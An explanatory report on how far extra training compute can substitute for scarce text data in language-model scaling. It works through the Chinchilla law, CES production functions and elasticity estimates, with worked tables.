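# Substitution between compute and training data in models of AI progress

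## What does it mean for compute to substitute for data?

Forecasts of AI progress usually start from the resources used to build AI systems. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, require large amounts of computing power, or "compute", and text to learn from. As long as both grow together, a forecaster can track compute alone, but this stops working once text runs short. The forecast then also depends on how far extra compute can make up for the missing text. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a single number, the elasticity of substitution.

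Training compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text. Developers of the most advanced language models have multiplied their training compute by about five each year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at 3% a year. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, give a wider range of 0 to 10%, partly because Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade. They estimate that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens (word fragments) in 2024, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and on those trends the largest would catch up with the usable stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

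If compute grew fivefold a year and text grew 3% a year, developers would have 125 times the compute and 1.09 times the text after three years. A forecast of AI progress has to include an estimate of how much the extra compute would improve models with so little additional text.

### What goes into a training run

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and N is the number of parameters. The model processes text as tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word on average. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, and U is the number of distinct tokens available. D can exceed U because developers can run the model through the same text more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch. For example, training for four epochs on 350 billion distinct tokens gives U = 350 billion and D = 1.4 trillion.

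Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly 6ND. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. DeepMind trained Chinchilla in 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which by this formula took about 6 × 10²³ operations. Training on a repeated token takes as much compute as training on a new one.

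At each step the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Its loss, L, is the average penalty for having put too little probability on the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with a formula that people now call the Chinchilla law:

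L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because human text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even with perfect training. B/D^β is the added loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28, so doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by 21% and doubling the tokens cuts B/D^β by 18%.

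The two penalties together make up the reducible loss, the part that more parameters or more data could remove. Each penalty shrinks only as its own input grows, so if D is fixed, adding parameters cannot bring the loss below E + B/D^β.

### The elasticity of substitution

The Chinchilla law is what economists call a production function, a rule that gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, uses the term this way and argues that it fits AI well because every AI system has an explicit objective for scoring its output.

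An isoquant is a curve through all the input combinations that give the same output. On a chart of N against D, the isoquants of the Chinchilla law are its contours of equal loss. A large model trained on little text can have the same loss as a small model trained on a lot of text. The slope of the isoquant at any point is the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one input a developer could give up for a little more of the other without changing the output. It equals the ratio of the two inputs' marginal products, the extra output from a small addition of each.

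Moving along an isoquant towards more compute and less text, the developer finds each remaining token harder to do without, and it takes more and more compute to replace one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how quickly this happens:

σ = percentage change in the input ratio ÷ percentage change in the marginal rate of substitution, at constant output

A 10% change in the marginal rate of substitution goes with a 5% change in the mix of inputs when σ = 0.5, and a 20% change when σ = 2. According to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced the measure independently in 1932 and 1933, and Abba Lerner soon noted that it amounts to the curvature of the isoquant. The more sharply the isoquant bends, the lower σ is. A firm that minimises its costs picks the mix at which the marginal rate of substitution equals the ratio of the input prices,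 so σ also measures how strongly such firms shift their mix when relative prices change.

In general σ differs from point to point. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow worked out in 1961 which functions keep it the same everywhere. Bergstrom (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, sets out their result, the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function. For inputs x and y it is

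F = [γx^ρ + (1 − γ)y^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on x. At σ = 1 the exponent ρ is zero and the formula breaks down, but its limit is well behaved: F = x^γ · y^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas function. As σ falls to 0 the limit is F = min(x, y), the fixed-proportions or Leontief function, in which more of one input is useless without more of the other.

With γ = ½ and one unit of each input, output is 1 for every value of σ. If x then rises while y stays at 1, how much output grows depends on σ.

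| σ | Output at x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 10,000 | Ceiling as x grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.75 (complements) | 2.55 | 4.46 | 6.98 | 8 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.16 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.33 | 30.3 | 2,550 | none |

For σ = 0.5, the exponent ρ is −1, and the output at x = 100 is 2/(1/100 + 1) = 1.98. For σ = 1, the output is √100 = 10. For σ = 2, the exponent is ½, and the output is (½ × 10 + ½)² = 30.25.

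Real scaling laws need not belong to this family. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a scaling law as its production function for AI quality and notes that the law's form clearly departs from CES. The Chinchilla law departs from CES only because α and β differ slightly, and σ would be constant if they were equal.

### Why σ = 1 is the dividing line

When σ is below 1, the exponent ρ is negative, so x^ρ shrinks towards zero as x grows, leaving only the y term. Output then approaches a ceiling of y · (1 − γ)^(−σ/(1−σ)), which gives the 2 and the 8 in the table. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so x^ρ and output both grow without limit as x grows. The scarce input, y, is then not essential. With σ = 2 and no y, output is still x/4.

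The effect of doubling x also depends on σ. With σ = 0.5, going from 1 to 2 raises output by a third, but going from 100 to 200 raises it by only half a percent. With σ = 1, every doubling raises output by 41%. With σ = 2, the gains grow, from 46% when x goes from 1 to 2 to 89% when it goes from 100 to 200. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

The ceiling can be very high, though. With σ = 0.9 and equal weights, it is 512 times the starting output, and output might not come near it within a five-year forecast. The ceiling is also proportional to y, so if the stock of text grows by 3% a year, the ceiling does too. Where σ varies along the isoquant, the long-run result depends on the value σ settles at when the mix of compute and data is very lopsided, and that mix may be well outside the range of any experiment.

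### Loss, capability and revenue

Forecasters usually care about task performance, income or economic effects rather than loss itself. The same σ applies to each of these measures if it is an increasing function of output. For example, if revenue is an increasing function g of output F, one more unit of x adds g′ times as much to revenue as it adds to output, and so does one more unit of y. The factor g′ cancels in the ratio, so the marginal rate of substitution is unchanged at every point. Two combinations of inputs that give equal output also give equal revenue, so the isoquants are the same curves with new labels. The argument also works for loss, where g is decreasing, because the two minus signs cancel. In the CES case, Bergstrom's more general formula has an extra scale factor and an extra exponent for returns to scale, but σ = 1/(1 − ρ) whatever their values.

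Two forecasts can have the same σ and both have a ceiling, yet allow gains of very different sizes. In the table's σ = 0.5 row, output can at most double. Revenue could then grow at most eightfold if it rises with the cube of output, but only 7% if it rises with the tenth root. A σ of 1 or more also doesn't guarantee unlimited gains on every measure, since loss cannot fall below E however large the inputs are.

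Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model these two steps separately. One function relates parameters and tokens to quality, which they simplify to fixed proportions, and a separate linking function relates quality to the price customers will pay. They then vary only the linking function. When data is plentiful, profit-maximising spending on training can grow at most about 4.1-fold a year if price rises with the logarithm of quality, and at most about 7.6-fold if price rises linearly with quality. The isoquants are identical in the two cases, so even a well-measured value of σ must be combined with a linking function to forecast growth.

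### Three pairs of inputs

The elasticity of substitution, σ, stays the same when the output is relabelled but can change completely when the inputs are redefined. Writers on AI progress use the term for at least three pairs of inputs, and the value for one pair can't be used to infer the others.

Arguments about AI systems speeding up AI research most often concern substitution between compute and research labour. The output here is the rate at which algorithms improve, and the compute is what researchers use for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for this pair from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, by checking how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong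 substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, the estimate was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so by this measure the inputs are close to perfect complements.

Both figures are based on limited data. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was one third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Even a reliable estimate would leave the value of text unknown, because text is not one of the inputs.

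The two inputs in the Chinchilla law are parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Hao and Merrill estimate their elasticity of substitution, σ, at about 0.76, which makes them complements. But this trade-off is between model size and length of training, and both increase compute, since C is roughly 6ND. Raising D therefore adds both text and computation.

A forecaster facing a shortage of text needs the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute (C) and unique tokens (U). Output here is the lowest loss achievable by any method with C operations and U unique tokens. A developer might use extra compute to train a bigger model, train for more epochs, average the predictions of several models, or generate new text. Kim and colleagues study the extreme case, in which the text is fixed and compute is unlimited, and search over training settings for the lowest loss. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*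 (2026) treats runs that are short of text and runs that are short of compute as separate regimes and searches separately for the best model size in each, because the best use of a given amount of compute depends on which resource is scarce.

So σ for compute and unique tokens depends partly on training methods and can change as they improve. The Chinchilla law alone does not determine σ. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on fewer tokens than they had available, so they did not need to distinguish D from U, and the law does not include U. Applied literally to a run with many epochs, it would give the tenth reading of a page the same value as a new page.

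## Does the Chinchilla ratio show that compute and data must be used in fixed proportions?

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens for each parameter, and 20 has since become the field's rule of thumb for models of any size. This constant ratio doesn't show that parameters and tokens follow the fixed-proportions function, in which σ = 0 and a larger model is useless without more text. A best ratio can exist for any σ below 1, and it stays the same at every scale if the returns to both inputs diminish at the same rate. The experiments behind the rule of thumb imply a σ of about 0.75 between parameters and tokens.

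### How DeepMind arrived at 20

Before 2022, developers used most of their extra compute to train larger models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

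Hoffmann and colleagues used their 400 or so training runs to find the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes, from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths each. They then noted which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes on each. With compute fixed, a larger model processes fewer tokens. Loss plotted against model size formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom.
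- They fitted the Chinchilla law to all the final losses and calculated the best split from the formula.

The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 in the three methods, and the best number of tokens grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. If both powers are 0.5, four times the compute is best spent on twice the parameters and twice the tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. The 2020 estimates were 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. The 2020 team had used one schedule length for all runs, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

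DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and beat Gopher by over 7 percentage points.

### The corrected constants

The third method's constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which did not quite agree with the other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) explained the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication from Epoch AI. They recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the law.

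| | Original fit | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The original team's fitting software averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The same fault explains the paper's very narrow confidence intervals. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper also reported β as 0.28, rounded from 0.2849, which changes the predicted data penalty by about 13%. With the corrected constants, all three methods give a ratio near 20.

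### Why the best ratio hardly changes with scale

For a given amount of compute C, the best split minimises A/N^α + B/D^β while 6ND stays equal to C. A developer who raises N by 1% must lower D by about 1%. The first change reduces the loss by about 1% of αA/N^α, and the second increases it by about 1% of βB/D^β. At the best split the two cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting this into C = 6ND gives the best ratio:

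D/N = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

Compute enters only through the second factor. If α and β are equal, that factor's exponent is zero and the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/α) at every scale. In the replication, α and β are nearly equal, so a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the best ratio by only 16%. At Chinchilla's compute, the replication's constants give 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The original constants have a wider gap between α and β, and with them the same thousandfold increase would raise the ratio by 82%.

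The near-constant ratio has held up in further checks. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from the counts given by a standard formula. When they refitted the law with three versions of the counts, the compute-optimal ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time and fell by only about 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

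### Many elasticities fit the same ratio

Only training runs at ratios other than the best one can show whether compute and data must be used in fixed proportions. The table compares five CES functions, all with a best ratio of 20 tokens per parameter at every scale. For each function, it gives the compute needed to reach a given loss at 200 or 2,000 tokens per parameter, as a multiple of the compute needed at 20.

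| σ | Compute needed at 200 tokens per parameter | At 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 6.3 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 26 |
| 0.74 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Each entry is [(f^(a/2) + f^(−a/2))/2]^(2/a), where f is the ratio divided by 20 and a = 1/σ − 1. For example, if σ = 0.5 and f = 10, then a = 1 and the entry is [(3.16 + 0.32)/2]² = 3.0.

All five functions can give the same losses for models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, so developers who always used that ratio could not tell which row described their models. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) derives the same problem for people fitting scaling laws. If every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters, they cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of data or from an interaction between the two.

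The existence of a best ratio rules out values of σ of 1 or more. Doubling N and halving D leaves compute unchanged. If σ were 1, this swap would multiply output by the same factor from any starting point, so a developer who gained from it once should keep repeating it until the model was enormous and the training data negligible. If σ were above 1, both extremes would give better results than the middle. Hoffmann and colleagues instead found that loss was lowest between the extremes at each of their nine compute budgets. Parameters and tokens are therefore complements, and how quickly loss rises away from the best ratio depends on σ.

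### The elasticity between parameters and tokens

The value of σ follows from the Chinchilla law in a few steps. Let P = αA/N^α and Q = βB/D^β, which measure how much the loss falls for a given percentage increase in N and in D. The marginal rate of substitution is

(αA/N^(α+1)) ÷ (βB/D^(β+1))

Suppose a developer raises N by a small percentage n and lowers D by a percentage d, keeping the loss constant. Then:

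1. The gain from the parameters must equal the loss from the tokens, so Pn = Qd.
2. The input ratio N/D rises by n + d percent.
3. The marginal rate of substitution falls by (1 + α)n + (1 + β)d percent.

The elasticity is the second quantity divided by the third. Since n and d are in the proportion Q to P,

σ = (P + Q) / [(1 + α)Q + (1 + β)P]

At the compute-optimal split, P equals Q and σ simplifies to 2/(2 + α + β), which is 0.76 with the original exponents and 0.74 with the replication's. At other splits, σ lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β), a range of 0.75 to 0.78 with the original exponents and 0.73 to 0.74 with the replication's. The replication's standard errors, about 0.02 for each exponent, add an uncertainty of at most about 0.01 to σ.

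How the best ratio changes with compute depends on the difference between α and β, while σ depends on their sum. If the two exponents are equal, the best ratio stays constant as compute grows, whether both are 0.1 (σ = 0.91) or both are 3 (σ = 0.25).

If α and β are equal, the Chinchilla law is exactly a CES function with a relabelled output:

L = E + (A + B) · F^(−α), where F = [γN^(−α) + (1 − γ)D^(−α)]^(−1/α) and γ = A/(A + B)

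This is the CES formula with ρ = −α, so σ = 1/(1 + α) everywhere. The best ratio is 20 when B/A equals 20^α, which is about 2.85 for α = 0.35. Any other α can give the same ratio with a different B/A.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same constant changed A and the best ratio but had little effect on α, and therefore on σ. Adding or subtracting a constant changed α more. With shifts of up to about 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, which only moves σ between about 0.78 and 0.70.

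Newer models may have a somewhat higher σ. Hao and Merrill list exponents between 0.18 and 0.25, which Merrill and other co-authors fitted in 2026 to three families of language models. These exponents imply a σ between 0.81 and 0.83.

### Other formulas give other values

These estimates all assume that the penalties for too few parameters and too few tokens simply add up. Kaplan and colleagues combined them differently:

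L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here N_c and D_c are fitted constants, α_N is 0.076 and α_D is 0.103. The outer exponent only relabels the output, so it does not affect σ. Inside the brackets, the exponent is 0.076/0.103 = 0.74 on N and 1 on D. With these exponents, the same derivation gives σ = 2/(2 + 0.74 + 1) = 0.53 when P equals Q, and between 0.50 and 0.58 elsewhere.

This lower value depends heavily on the exponent of 1, which Kaplan and colleagues did not estimate. They chose it because they expected the harm from overfitting, where a model learns accidental features of its training text, to shrink in proportion to 1/D on large datasets. They called this principle more speculative than their others, although the resulting formula fitted their data well except on the smallest dataset. If the two power laws were added instead, with the same α_N and α_D, σ would be 0.92. So knowing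 exactly how loss falls with parameters alone, and with data alone, would not determine σ.

D is also defined differently in this formula, as the size of the dataset. Training continued until the loss on unseen text stopped improving, so small datasets could be repeated many times. The 0.53 therefore estimates a different quantity than the 0.74 and 0.76 do.

Kaplan and colleagues had a second formula for models with plentiful data, in which the loss depends on parameters and training steps:

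L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

S is the number of steps, adjusted for the amount of text the model processes in each one, and S_c is another constant. At a given loss, tokens processed are proportional to S, so this σ is comparable with Chinchilla's. At the compute-optimal point, σ is 2/(2 + 0.077 + 0.76) = 0.70. Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. gave developers conflicting advice about the ratio, but their formulas imply similar elasticities. Kaplan et al.'s exponents differ tenfold, so the best ratio shifts quickly with scale, but the elasticity at the compute-optimal point depends on the exponents' sum, which is close to Chinchilla's.

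The additive form often fits significantly worse than the alternatives and lacks theoretical support, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) compared several formulas on runs with many tokens per parameter and found that the additive one left large, systematic errors. At the other extreme, Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because those runs had much higher losses than the law predicts. A σ of about 0.75 is therefore a reasonable summary near the usual ratios, but it is much less certain far from them.

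*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* estimates σ for image classifiers, treating images, training steps and parameters as three separate inputs. Its printed formula for the elasticity gives the reciprocal of σ and pairs the powers of the inputs with the wrong coefficients. The published values correct only the first error, which makes σ between images and the other inputs look close to 1, the Cobb-Douglas value, in two-class tasks. Recalculating from the study's fitted constants gives a σ of about 0.88 between images and steps, 0.75 between images and parameters, and 0.65 between steps and parameters. For tasks with 500 classes, all three are close to 0.7. These figures come from adapting an already trained model to new tasks, so they are only loosely comparable with those for language models, but they too are below 1 and well above zero.

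### Fixed proportions as a simplification

Although Hao and Merrill derive a σ of about 0.76, their economic model sets quality to min(aN^α, bD^β), where a and b measure how efficiently training uses parameters and data. They argue that parameters and tokens are approximately complements, since a developer must increase both to avoid diminishing returns. The simplification also makes the model easier to solve, because N determines the best D and profit then depends on a single variable. They call it "a quite reasonable approximation".

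For a firm that stays at the best ratio, the minimum function can match the Chinchilla law, including the diminishing returns to scaling up both inputs. But for moderate departures from that ratio, a σ of 0.76 implies results much closer to Cobb-Douglas than to fixed proportions, as the compute table shows.

Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much text would suit a model of 15 billion parameters, and under fixed proportions the other 265 billion would not have lowered Gopher's loss. Gopher did use compute inefficiently, but with the replication's constants, its reducible loss is about a third lower than that of a 15-billion-parameter model trained on the same text.

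The assumption also determines how firms in the model behave. Hao and Merrill prove that a profit-maximising firm always uses the fixed ratio, even though their model includes the cost of running the finished system. With σ = 0, a firm that trained a smaller model for longer would get a worse product, however much it saved on running costs. The assumption matters even more for their results on investment when data is limited, because extra compute then brings no improvement.

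### Training far past the ratio

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers who expect many users often train models on far more than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, accepting a higher training bill for a model that is cheaper to run. Besiroglu and colleagues also think a smaller model trained for longer is usually the better choice once running costs are included. Developers who do this are moving along an isoquant, replacing parameters with tokens. If σ were zero, the additional training would not improve the model.

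Processing T tokens for users adds about 2NT operations to the 6ND used in training. Minimising the total at a constant loss changes the earlier condition to

αA/N^α = (1 + T/3D) · βB/D^β

If T is zero, this is the compute-optimal split. As T grows, βB/D^β on the right-hand side must be smaller for the two sides to be equal, so the best choice moves towards fewer parameters and more tokens.

Under the replication's constants, the compute-optimal model for Chinchilla's budget has 73 billion parameters and is trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. A model half that size can reach the same loss with 3.4 trillion tokens, or 93 per parameter. Training it takes 26% more compute, but running it takes half as much compute per token, so it uses less compute overall once it has processed about 2.1 trillion tokens for users. At about 8 trillion tokens of use, it reaches that loss with less total compute than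 a model of any other size.

Shrinking the model further soon requires much more text and compute. A model a quarter of the original size needs 24 trillion tokens, or about 1,300 per parameter, and 4.5 times the training compute. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, no amount of text is enough, because the loss due to the model's small size alone exceeds the original's entire reducible loss. Overtraining is thus good evidence against fixed proportions, and it is consistent with parameters and tokens being complements. It provides less evidence about developers who are short of text, because they have to move along the isoquant in the opposite direction.

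## How much data can compute replace if each token is read once?

A developer who is short of text has to train a larger model on fewer tokens. If the model reads each token once, the Chinchilla law implies that reaching the same loss with half the text takes only about 25% more training compute. Using a quarter of the text takes about four times the compute, and below about 14% of the text, no amount of compute is enough. The elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and unique tokens rises from 0 at the compute-optimal split to about 0.74 when compute is abundant.

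### Ample text and scarce text

The σ of about 0.75 between parameters and tokens does not carry over to compute and unique tokens, because reading an extra token uses up compute that could have gone into a larger model. In a single pass, the number of tokens processed, D, cannot exceed the number available, U. A developer who reads all the text can afford N = C/(6U) parameters. Putting this into the Chinchilla law gives

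L = E + A(6U/C)^α + B/U^β

U now appears twice. More text lowers the last term but raises the middle one, because the same compute can then train only a smaller model.

With Chinchilla's compute, for example, the best single-pass run uses about 1.4 trillion tokens. A developer with 3 trillion tokens would leave more than half of them unused, so only more compute would lower the loss, not another trillion tokens. A developer with 700 billion tokens would use all of them. Extra compute could then only go toward a larger model, while extra text would lower the loss even with the same compute.

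### Deriving σ when text is scarce

The derivation reuses P = αA/N^α and Q = βB/U^β, the gains from a given percentage increase in parameters and in tokens read. With text fixed, a 1% increase in compute goes entirely into parameters, so the gain is P. With compute fixed, a 1% increase in text gives a gain of only Q − P, because the model has to shrink by 1% to offset the extra reading. Text is scarce when this gain is positive, meaning Q exceeds P.

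The marginal rate of substitution, here the value of one more token relative to one more operation, is

[(Q − P)/P] × (C/U)

Suppose the developer gives up some text and adds just enough compute to keep the loss constant, so that C/U rises by 1%. N is proportional to C/U, so it also rises by 1%, and P falls by α percent. The text shrinks by P/Q percent, so Q rises by βP/Q percent. Together, these changes widen the gap Q − P by (α + β)P/(Q − P) percent. The marginal rate of substitution therefore rises by 1 percent from C/U, α percent from the fall in P, and (α + β)P/(Q − P) percent from the wider gap. Dividing the 1% change in the input ratio by this total gives

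σ = 1 / [(1 + α) + (α + β)P/(Q − P)]

At the compute-optimal split, P equals Q, so the last term is infinite and σ is 0. As compute becomes abundant, P shrinks towards zero and σ rises towards 1/(1 + α), which is 0.74 if α is 0.35. Because σ stays below 1, compute and unique tokens are complements, and there is a limit to what extra compute alone can achieve.

### Why the same formula supports both sides

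Under the Chinchilla law, a developer at the compute-optimal point who loses 10% of the text can make up for it with 0.4% more compute, even though σ is 0 there. Under fixed proportions, where σ is also 0, no amount of compute would make up for the loss. The Chinchilla elasticity is 0 because an extra token has no value at the compute-optimal point. A small shortage of text raises that value only slightly, but the percentage increase is infinite because the value starts at zero.

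People who expect a text shortage to stall progress can cite this σ of 0, the fact that σ stays below 1, and the minimum amount of text, while those who expect compute to fill the gap can cite how little extra compute is needed to replace the first half of the text. Both are right about the formula, but they describe different parts of the same isoquant. A CES function cannot reproduce the whole curve. If σ is above 0, an extra unit of either input always raises a CES function's output, whereas here extra text adds nothing until text becomes scarce.

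### What it costs to replace text

The arithmetic is simplest with α = β = 0.35, which is close to the replication's values. At a compute-optimal start, the penalties for too few parameters and too few tokens are then equal. Call each of them 1, so the reducible loss is 2. If the developer halves the text:

1. The data penalty rises to 2^0.35, or 1.275.
2. To keep the total at 2, the parameter penalty has to fall to 0.725.
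3. That takes 0.725^(−1/0.35), or about 2.5 times as many parameters.
4. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises to 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times the original.

The table repeats these steps for other amounts of text, starting from 20 tokens per parameter.

| Text, as a share of the start | Parameters needed | Compute needed | Tokens per parameter | σ at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
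| 100% | 1× | 1× | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.1× | 1.004× | 16 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 1.4× | 1.03× | 11 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 2.5× | 1.25× | 4 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 16× | 4.1× | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 57× | 11× | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 15% | 3,500× | 530× | 0.0009 | 0.73 |
| 13.8% | no number is enough | no amount is enough | – | 0.74 (limit) |

For a model like Chinchilla, the 25% row means training 1.15 trillion parameters on 350 billion tokens instead of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 13.8% of the text, the data penalty doubles to 2, which equals the original model's entire reducible loss, so even an infinitely large model could only match the original.

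The blog Educating Silicon made a similar calculation with the replication's constants. A model ten times the optimal size needs 29% of the tokens and 2.9 times the compute, and one 100 times the optimal size needs 19% of the tokens and 19 times the compute. The formula's limit is 14% of the tokens. The blog gives the limit as about 16%, which is actually its figure for a model 1,000 times the optimal size. It suggests that such oversized models might make sense in robotics or medicine, where data is scarce, if there is no better use for the compute. The compute could also be used to train on the same text again.

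### Developers who start with text to spare

Few recent models are trained on just 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compiled this ratio for 257 base models (models before any further training for chat or other uses). Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median was 210 tokens per parameter for those with 10 to 100 billion parameters and 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion.

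These developers have chosen smaller models that are cheaper to run. They could therefore use much less text before training became more expensive, but their models would be larger and cost more to run. With both exponents at 0.35, a developer at 210 tokens per parameter could move to the compute-optimal split and reach the same loss with a quarter of the text and 38% less training compute. The model would be 2.6 times larger and cost about 2.6 times as much per token to run. With the original training compute, the developer could reach the same loss with about a tenth of the text by training a model about ten times larger.

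Gopher, by contrast, was trained on about one token per parameter, fewer than is compute-optimal. By the same formula, it used about a third of the text and twice the compute of a compute-optimal model with the same loss.

### How far the minimum moves

At a compute-optimal start, the data penalty makes up α/(α + β) of the reducible loss. It can grow until it accounts for all of it, so the minimum share of the text is

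[α/(α + β)]^(1/β)

This depends only on the exponents, and published exponents vary a lot.

| Source of the exponents | α | β | Compute at 50% of the text | Compute at 25% | Minimum text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.21× | 3.2× | 12% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.26× | 4.3× | 14% |
| The same, with five outliers kept | 0.345 | 0.452 | 1.30× | 6.0× | 16% |
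| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (two-layer models) | 0.365 | 0.503 | 1.34× | 9.2× | 18% |
| Hao and Merrill, first model family | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.14× | 2.0× | 5.5% |
| Second family | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.14× | 1.9× | 4.7% |
| Third family | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.12× | 1.7× | 2.8% |

In all seven fits, replacing half the text takes only 12% to 34% more compute. The fits differ more on replacing three quarters of it, which takes between 1.7 and 9.2 times the original compute. The minimum share of the original text that is still needed also varies, from about 3% to 18%. The limiting value of σ varies much less, from 0.73 to 0.85.

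Smaller exponents make text easier to replace because the data penalty then grows more slowly as the amount of text shrinks. But they may partly result from underestimating E, the loss of an ideal predictor. If E is too low, the fit treats some unavoidable loss as reducible, and smaller exponents can compensate. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) explains that E is the hardest constant to estimate because it requires runs that combine large models with plentiful data. Bryant and Liu fitted their own formula, which also includes E and α, to resampled versions of one set of 238 runs and got 95% intervals of 0 to 2.17 for E and 0.11 to 0.33 for α.

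### Very large models on very little text

The rows of the first table that require the most compute are supported by few runs or none. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs go down to 0.036 tokens per parameter, but only five of the 245 that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered are below 0.4. The 25% row, at 0.3, is in that sparse region, and the 15% row has a ratio far below that of any run. Some of the oversized models in the sparse region had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain why. If those losses are typical, replacing three quarters of the text takes more compute than the table shows.

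Scaling laws can also predict badly at ratios of tokens to parameters far from those used to fit them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* tested this with models of 5 to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other combined ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes. Laws fitted to the second set predicted new runs better in 97.3% of comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the first set implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.36, and the second to the power 0.68. Of 24 published sets of runs, 13 failed the study's test for enough variety in the ratios, though Hoffmann and colleagues' set passed.

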